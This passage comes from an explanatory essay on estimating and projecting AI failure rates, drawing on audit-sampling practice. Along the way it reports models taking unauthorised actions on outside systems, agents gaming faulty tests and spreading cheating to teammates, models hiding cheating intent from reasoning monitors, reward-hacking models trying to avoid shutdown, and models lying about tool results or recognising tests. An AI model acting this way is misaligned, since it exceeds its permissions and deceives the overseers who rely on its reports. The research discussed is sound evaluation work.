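| September 12 | Anthropic adds Opus 3 to the second group and reports that it has found the root causes |
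| September 18 | The last of the fixes is in place |

The September 9 boundary comes from a notice quoted at the time in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). The notice named specific models and dates but omitted Opus 3, so anyone who had examined every request inside the boundary would have missed the ones to that model. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company added Opus 3 only ten minutes before it announced that it had found the root causes.

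The search was slow because the first complaints looked like normal variation and three overlapping bugs produced mixed symptoms that pointed to no single cause, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes two more reasons from the company. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. The same controls would make it hard to examine every conversation inside a boundary. Testers who are allowed to read only some of those conversations can sample them as a separate stratum, but this gives them an estimate for the stratum rather than a count.

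Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, when users complained for six weeks about widely varying symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes were responsible, each affecting different traffic over a different period. The changes did not affect the model's weights or the interface that other software uses to reach it. In both episodes, a tester who traced one bad response to one bug and stopped there would have explained only some of the failures.

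Even so, Anthropic could eventually name the causes, the models and the dates. An auditor with access to the conversations could have examined the affected ones and projected from the rest, as in the outage example.

### When a software fault is only part of the cause

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a harder case. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

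The natural set to check was every test run that had internet access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set that contained a fourth. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

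The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. A scan that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Anthropic can correct the misconfiguration, and runs without internet access can't reach outside systems, but this contains only part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the failure to two problems in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. The misconfiguration therefore explains how the first group of models reached real systems, but the behaviour isn't limited to runs with that misconfiguration. An auditor who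 set aside the accidental internet access as an anomaly would still have to project the models' willingness to misuse such access.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

When a failure comes from the model itself, an auditor may not be able to confine it to a faulty server or a particular hour. The obvious alternative is to confine it to the prompt. If a chatbot failed on one strange request, perhaps only that request is affected.

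Angell and colleagues ran two experiments that are evidence against this. In the first, they gave the five small models their 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. They took one response to each request with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then 10,000 responses with the usual randomness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
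|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is a rise from 5 requests to about 232. A tester who saw only the single responses might have set aside the five failures as anomalies, even though the model could fail on most of the requests.

Errors by the judge may account for some of the rise. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes this error less often. If all of that model's apparent failures were false alarms, the false alarm rate would be about 1 in 50,000. That rate would explain apparent failures on about 18% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, but they occurred on 74%. This assumes that the judge is equally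 accurate on both models' responses.

Rare failures also take many runs to reproduce. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. A hundred reruns without a failure don't show that the original failure was a fluke, or that a neighbouring prompt lies outside the boundary.

In their second experiment, Angell and colleagues used the 25 paraphrases of each request that another model, Grok-3, had written for their test of predictions. The paraphrases were as openly harmful as the originals and used no tricks. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each one by importance sampling. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of answering harmfully. The chance was 19% for the worst of the 25 paraphrases, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently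 spread". For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

These are the worst of 25 versions, so an ordinary rewording will usually have a smaller effect. Still, a tester who drew the boundary around the original wording would have left a far more dangerous prompt outside it. Drawing it around the topic would be safer, but server logs don't record topics. Another model would have to sort the conversations by topic, and it would make errors. The testers would also still need evidence that the fault doesn't occur outside that topic.

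### Narrow training with broad effects

Sometimes the fault goes well beyond the topic. Vaid cites several experiments in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way then misbehaved in others. In the best known, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

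In one variation on the experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, so a tester who blamed "bad code in the training data" would have been wrong. In another variation, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and its broad misbehaviour was then confined to prompts with that trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary prompts without finding any sign of the failure.

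The narrow training doesn't have to involve anything harmful. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to game the scoring of harmless tasks, and some of the models then did things such as trying to avoid shutdown.

All these experiments were designed to produce bad behaviour, so they don't show how often an ordinary chatbot failure has such a broad cause. They do show that a tester who finds a failure in code can't assume the model's medical or legal answers are sound without evidence about those answers.

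### Cheating that passes between agents

In a team of agents, one agent's failure may be caused by another agent's work. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid told them not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

Vaid could trace some of the cheating to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that saw an empty record of earlier work and did not read the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A developer could search its logs for every run whose instructions contained the sentence. This would give the failure a usable but incomplete boundary, because a few agents cheated without the sentence.

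Exposure to a teammate's cheat is harder to contain. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no warnings from the honest agents, the share of the others that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so not all of them were copying. Still, a tester who isolated the planted cheater and counted one failure would have missed dozens more. The containment boundary would have to include every agent that could read the affected record.

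Showing that the cause is contained might also require checking later tasks. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, while 32% of agents that started with an empty record cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be due to chance. Ending the conversation therefore seems to remove most of the effect.

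Other results suggest that the spread has limits. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which puts the upper bound on its cheating rate there at about 3.6%. But a tester can rely on such limits only after measuring them for the model and kind of teamwork in question, and Vaid tested only programming problems.

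### Can interpretability supply the proof?

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. In principle, testers could use it as connection logs were used in the outage, by identifying the internal mechanism behind a failure and then checking every other conversation for that mechanism.

To show that the cause of a failure is contained, auditors would have to establish that a particular mechanism produced it and that nothing else in the model produces the same failure elsewhere. Current tools can help with the first requirement, since it concerns a single event. The second requires a nearly complete account of the model, which leading teams no longer make their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but now focuses more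 on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Part of Lindsey's reason for the change is a growing need for root-cause analysis of misbehaviour. This analysis often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision. The model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for this because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

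*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. One model is trained to describe the activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. The tool helped the researchers diagnose behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6, including cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so they checked their findings by other methods. A tester could use such a description as a hypothesis about the cause of a failure, but would then have to change the suspected factor and see whether the failure stopped. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the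 team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Testers could also look for a signal of the failure inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and probes that can detect it at scale. Running such a probe on every conversation outside a proposed boundary would be far better than reading a sample of 2,000. But the signal may not cause the cheating, and a conversation without it might still contain another kind of failure. The probe would also make mistakes, as any judge does.

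Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that a network's neurons are its legible building blocks, and that researchers can now understand most of them, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, it may become much easier to prove that the cause of a failure is contained. Testers would still have to work out which combinations of neurons lead to a failure, and on which untried prompts.

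### What a patch does to earlier evidence

Developers usually respond to a failure by changing the system. The estimate of 1,500 failures is still valid for the month it covers, but the patched chatbot's conversations are a new population that the old sample doesn't represent.

Rerunning the failed conversations on the patched chatbot shows whether the patch works on those conversations, but not whether it has fixed related failures or caused new ones. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent, which chat tests alone would have missed.

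A patch can also make failures harder to detect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Vaid summarises, used a monitor that detected cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When they trained the model against the monitor under strong pressure, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent there. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment can arise even when training penalises only the final actions, and that it carries over to unseen tasks. If testers use the same judge before and after such a patch, the failure rate may appear to fall because the judge now misses more failures.

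Changes outside the model can matter just as much. The load-balancing change in August 2025 multiplied the share of requests affected by an existing bug by up to 20, and the complaints about Claude Code in 2026 came from product changes. A developer can apply old evidence to part of the new system only by showing that the change can't affect that part. This might be possible after repairing a database connection, if the developer can tell from the logs which conversations use the database. It would rarely be possible after retraining the model, because the same weights produce every response.

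In most cases, then, the patched chatbot needs a new sample, and a small one won't show much. Suppose the developer installs the patch two thirds of the way through the month, and all three failures in the sample of 2,000 came earlier. About 667 of the sampled conversations came after the patch, and none of them failed. The upper bound on the patched chatbot's failure rate is 3.0/667, or 0.45%, which is higher than the 0.39% bound for the whole sample with its three failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a patch had halved a failure rate of 0.15%, the developer would need about 25,000 conversations from each version.

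Frequent patches leave even less evidence about each version. A developer who changes the chatbot every week and reads 2,000 conversations a month has about 500 for each version. If none of the 500 fails, the upper bound on that version's failure rate is still 0.6%, or 6,000 failures per million conversations. The developer may also have replaced that version by the time the testers finish reading.

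## Do projected AI failure rates hold after release?

Every new version of the chatbot starts with no record of real use. Before release, its developer can only test it and project the results to conversations that haven't happened yet. For that projection to hold:

- The testers must define the population, for example all conversations in the first month.
- They must draw test items at random from that population, or from something very like it.
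- They must count failures in the unit that the claim is about, such as conversations or responses.
- The units must be roughly independent, or the calculation must allow for their dependence.
- The judge must be accurate enough for a failure this rare.
- The model, the software around it and its behaviour must be the same in the test as in use.

A random sample of last month's logs comes from the right population and records what the chatbot did. So for last month, the testers only have to worry about the unit, independence and the judge.

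### Responses that fail together

Suppose the testers pick 200 customers at random and read ten conversations from each, instead of drawing 2,000 conversations one by one. A customer who gets one bad answer may well get others, because people tend to ask about similar things. The 2,000 conversations therefore carry less information than 2,000 separate draws. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

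design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of units in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between units in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, units in the same cluster are no more alike than any other units, and if it is 1, they all pass or fail together. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect. In Kaur's example, clusters of ten with ρ = 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9, so the 2,000 conversations would have an effective sample size of about 1,050. With clusters of 25, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size would be about 590.

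The loss in effective sample size can be larger in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 responses to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 among responses to the same one. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

If none of the 2,000 conversations failed, the usual upper bound would be 0.15%. Dividing 3.0 by the effective sample size of 1,050 raises the bound to about 0.29%, but Kaur warns against this shortcut because the effective sample size is not a count of real trials. A beta-binomial model is the better method because it lets the failure rate vary between customers. With ten conversations per customer and ρ = 0.1, this model gives a bound of about 0.21%.

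Running the same prompts more times soon stops helping, because the responses to one prompt can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent responses, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.258, that is about four independent responses per prompt. The 1/ρ limit also applies to repeated ratings from one judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

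Testers who draw individual conversations at random from the month don't need this correction, even if failures bunch together in the population. But they do need to consider bunching when they project to another month. An outage that spoils 400 conversations is a single event, and another month could have no outages or three.

### Four failures in 328 prompts

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, is a historical example of an unclear sampling unit. According to Kaur, the card reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

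But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Estimating how often users would receive a harmful response requires the share of responses that were harmful, which the card doesn't give. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card mentions that one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which suggests that failures were concentrated in a few prompts. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, the 1,640 responses would give about as much information as 550 independent ones.

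Kaur also checked nine public safety disclosures from leading developers. Only one result in them included exact counts of both failures and trials, and none included the information needed to correct for clustering.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

Write θ for the true failure rate, q₁ for the share of real failures that the judge flags, and q₀ for the share of sound conversations that it passes. The share of conversations that it flags is then

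p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. The judge flagged 3 of the 2,000 sampled conversations, so p is 0.15%. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real failures.

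| Sound conversations wrongly flagged | Corrected estimate for the month |
|---|---|
| None | 1,667 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,112 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 556 |
| 1 in 500 | −557 |

The negative estimate means that the judge's false alarms alone would be expected to produce more than three flags, so the sample contains no evidence of real failures.

When failures are rarer, a larger share of the judge's flags are false. If 1 conversation in 100,000 fails and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, about 99% of its flags will be false.

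The testers could measure the judge's false alarm rate by having people label some conversations, but they would need many. Even if the judge passed all of 1,000 conversations that people had labelled sound, the upper bound on its false alarm rate would be 0.3%, twice the failure rate that the testers are trying to measure. Having people reread the three flagged conversations takes much less work. This would catch the false alarms, but not any failures that the judge missed among the other 1,997.

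*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the denominator of the correction, q₀ + q₁ − 1, to measure the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and the correction becomes unstable as it approaches 0. When failures are rare, a judge can score high even if most of its flags are false. The judge with 1 false alarm in 1,000 scores 0.899, but about two thirds of its flags are false.

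Fiedler mainly warns against measuring a judge's errors on one model and reusing the result for another. On biology questions from a public benchmark, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, a shared correction ranked the more accurate model below the less accurate one with high confidence. So a developer who checked the judge on last year's chatbot can't assume the same correction works for the new one.

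Even with an accurate judge, a projected failure rate can depend heavily on how failure is defined. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each on several models. For a small Gemma model, the projection was 5,361 failures per 100,000 responses if only harmful responses counted, and 19,504 if every failure to refuse counted. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the same two definitions gave 1,262 and 1,715. Gemma's projected rate was therefore about 4 times as high under the first definition and about 11 times as high under the second. Broadwater multiplies such rates by the expected number of queries to predict incidents after release, but the prediction holds only for a service whose users send prompts like those 90.

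### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to meet most of these conditions before release. Their method, deployment simulation, starts from conversations with the model already in use. They pick user messages uniformly at random and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 Thinking labels the final response for each known kind. The forecast for each kind is the share of responses with that label. After release, the researchers label real traffic in the same way and compare its rates with the forecasts.

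The sampling unit is a single response, which avoids the problem with the Claude 2 figure. The population covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly concerned dishonest conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

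The same judge labelled the simulated and real responses, so a good match shows that the projection worked, but not that the judge's labels were correct. A judge that missed half of all failures in both sets could still produce a perfect match.

### Random conversations against difficult ones

OpenAI already had a set called Challenging Prompts, which are real user messages chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, which gave 27 changes to predict.

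When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Across all 27 changes the gap was smaller, with 20 correct predictions (74%) for the simulation and 16 (59%) for the difficult prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% in its key points without mentioning that it covers only large changes. A developer can't apply that restriction before release, because it depends on the failure rate after release.

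Three of the six misses on the difficult prompts were for extremism. No model failed any of the difficult extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. The real rate rose 18-fold, fell by more than half and then rose more than fivefold.

To turn the difficult prompts into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β.

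If α is 1, doubling the failure rate on the prompts doubles the predicted rate in use. They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used those estimates and GPT-5.4's test result to predict its failure rate in use. They added half a failure to each count because zero has no logarithm.

Three earlier models provide very few points for fitting a line with two unknowns. On prompts about non-violent crime, those models failed 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the time, while their rates in use were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000 responses. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts. The line predicted a rate in use of 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4.

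The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast | Forecast from difficult prompts | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
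| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | none | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

The simulation gave the more accurate rate for six of the nine kinds of content. The strength of this evidence depends on which forecasts one uses. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, before looking at the real rates. After seeing the real rates, they found and fixed a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were.

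The probability of an advantage at least this large arising by chance was 13% for the original forecasts, 0.6% for the revised ones and 4.7% after the correction. Williams and colleagues say the 4.7% result should not count as confirmation. The original forecasts were made wholly before release, so they are the closest to what a developer would have at the time, and they did not show a clear advantage by the usual 5% standard.

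### Assuming that nothing changes

Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would also beat the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it didn't do better on average (p = 0.66).

The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Lying about tools is the best example in its favour, since the rate more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. But assuming no change would have been much more accurate for fabricated facts. The simulation seems most useful as a warning that a rate is about to change, though some of its warnings will be false.

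OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases in the study. With an error of that size, if the forecast were 1,500 failures in a month, the actual number would be 1,000 or 2,250. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The forecast was for a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose.

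Random sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The study had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2. If the simulation used all of them, 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, which gives an upper bound of 7.75/200,000, or 3.9 per 100,000. The real rate was nine times that bound. A confidence bound accounts for random sampling error but not for differences between the test and real use.

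### Where the errors came from

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. The users' messages then came from the same period as the real rates, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from how the researchers ran the model. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated responses in old conversations with those in new ones, which isolated the effect of changes in what users asked.

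Most of the largest errors came from the way the researchers ran the model. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference between the simulation software and the software that serves real users, which they have since fixed. Only a later release can show whether the fix would have corrected the calculator forecast.

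Changes in use mattered less, but they still limit how long a forecast stays valid. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which they had not done.

AI agents are harder to replay because they may edit files or call other services, and the researchers can't let an untested model do this on live systems. So in a further experiment, with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, they had another model imitate the tools. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time,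 past tool results and read-only access to other services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This doesn't prove that rare failures occur as often in simulated sessions as in real ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Projection also fails if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Suppose a model fails 0.15% of the time in real use, recognises 99% of tests and never fails the ones it recognises. Its measured failure rate would be 0.0015%, a hundred times too low, and running more tests would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

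Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such awareness in GPT-5.2.

| Sign | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The copy classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones, and the other two signs were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. This similarity is probably the clearest advantage of replaying real conversations. The comparison measures how recognisable the traditional tests are, but not how much the model's failure rate changes when it recognises one.

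A random sample of logs avoids the problem for the period that it covers, because those conversations were never tests.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors usually can't see a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions from the public conversations were right 63.9% of the time about which of two OpenAI models would have the lower rate of a behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

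A model's private reasoning helps a judge spot dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't read it either. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and related behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined the public data in more detail and found that errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to tool use and long tasks. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages. An auditor could reasonably use such data to estimate roughly how often a chatbot produces hateful content, but not how often an agent falsely reports that it has finished a job.

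Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with an OpenAI model judging the responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes tests, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. The agreement is only about the models' order, so it doesn't validate a failure rate for any of them.

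No other developer or institute appears to have published a comparable check of forecasts against its own real traffic. The evidence comes from one company's models, and that company's researchers both made and checked the forecasts.

### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a month, a failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times.

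A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest weighted sampling as a next step, which could help if the developer knows which kinds of conversations to sample more heavily.

New kinds of failure are harder still, because nobody has written a label for them. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses. This assumes that the audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times. The main evidence for that is one past success on a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the audit found calculator hacking, which was new with that model and fairly common.

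Some failures can't appear in a simulation of any size. If a new model comes with a tool that the old one lacked, the old conversations contain no requests that depend on it. The developer has to test those uses separately, with prompts that testers write, and has no record for estimating how common those uses will be.

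## How auditors and AI developers treat the failures they find

Every estimate so far assumes that testers keep a failure in the count unless they can prove its cause is contained. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from financial auditors, whom researchers have studied since the 1980s.

### Experiments on auditors

Burgstahler and Jiambalvo also studied how auditors treat errors that seem untypical of an account. According to Hendriks and colleagues, a large majority of auditors favoured isolating such errors, and other studies found similar behaviour.

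Burgstahler and Jiambalvo thought auditors did this because the errors looked unique. *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency on Projection* (Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, 1994) tested that explanation by varying how common the error seemed and the containment information, which indicates whether an error is limited to a well-defined part of the untested items. Frequency affected the auditors' decisions, but containment information had a strong effect however common the error seemed, so auditors were not reacting only to how unusual an error seemed. *Projecting sample misstatements to audit populations* also found that auditors relied on containment information, and used their verbal reports to describe how they did so.

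This is partly reassuring, because ISA 530 now requires auditors to establish containment. But the researchers supply the containment information in an experiment, while on a real audit it may come from a manager at the company, who explains that only the temporary staff in March made this mistake. An auditor who gives that explanation a lot of weight still has to check it, and the experiment doesn't show whether auditors would.

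In *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997), Hermanson asked 141 auditors from five of the six largest firms whether they would project or isolate each of six errors. Auditors were more likely to project if their firm had a more structured approach to auditing or if they had more experience with the task. Control risk, the risk that a company's own checks will miss an error, made no difference, though it arguably should have, since weak checks make similar errors elsewhere in the account more likely.

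In *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors*, Reisch, McKenzie and Friedberg (2003) gave 78 state auditors four cases each. The cases covered every combination of systematic or non-systematic and intentional or unintentional errors. The auditors projected systematic errors more often than non-systematic ones, and whether an error was intentional generally made no difference.

It makes sense to project a systematic error because it is likely to recur. But an auditor also has the best chance of properly isolating this kind of error, as with the branch that used the wrong formula for its inventory. A random slip has no cause that shows where else it could have happened, so an auditor has very little basis for isolating it.

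Stricter wording in audit standards may help. In *How many needles are in the haystack?*, Baumeister and Pott (2019) studied how sensitive containment judgments are to changes in the standards. The paper is part of Baumeister's dissertation, *Sample size and error containment judgments in non-statistical audit sampling* (2019), which examines the first revision of Germany's sampling standards in thirty years. Baumeister concludes that the new guidance could make auditors more alert to arbitrary containment, though this conclusion rests partly on the researchers' expectations of the guidance and partly on their experimental results.

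### What auditors' files show

Elder and Allen (1998), in *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, used records of real audits by three large accounting firms to study how auditors handled errors in inventory and in money owed by customers. The auditors often failed to project these errors, although the American standard required it. The reason they recorded most often was that the error was immaterial (too small to matter).

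Most of the errors were small, but a small error in a sample can indicate a large one in the account. In the PCAOB's example, overstatements of $3,000 in the sample project to $60,000 across the account. If the auditor's limit is $50,000 and they dismiss the $3,000 as immaterial, they will approve an account they should have questioned. The auditors in the study also didn't explicitly allow for sampling risk, and doing so would have raised the projected figure further.

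Auditors also left errors out of their projections when they considered them contained. Elder and Allen suggest that they used this strategy for large errors, which would have been hard to dismiss as immaterial. This could mean that auditors look for a way to isolate an error when projecting it would cause trouble, or that they investigate large errors more thoroughly and so more often find that the errors really are contained.

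Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, examined 160 uses of sampling at one large firm. All of them came after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American law that tightened the regulation of auditors and created the PCAOB. Errors were smaller and rarer than in earlier studies, samples were larger, and auditors were better at evaluating the errors they found. But with fewer errors, auditors had fewer occasions to isolate one, and a single firm may not be typical.

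The six large firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed differed widely on whether auditors could isolate an error instead of projecting it. One firm prohibited isolation. Another said it happened less than half of the time its auditors used sampling to test accounts, and that they didn't need to consult anyone outside the team. "Less than half" could mean 2% or 45%, but a firm probably wouldn't describe something extremely rare that way.

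The firms' experts also described the problem that Elder and Allen found in the 1990s. One said teams sometimes leave out an error because it is small, without recognising that the projected error plus sampling risk might be material. Another said most auditors can't recalculate a projection by hand and don't understand which errors make it large.

Two of the firms also said that, after finding deviations in a test of controls, their teams could double the sample and accept the control if the additional items had none. Suppose a control fails 5% of the time, often enough that the auditor should reject it. A sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of containing no deviations. If the auditor may draw another 60 whenever the first sample contains deviations, the chance of wrongly accepting the control rises to 9.0%. An expert at another firm said its teams typically don't expand the sample because they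 would probably find more deviations.

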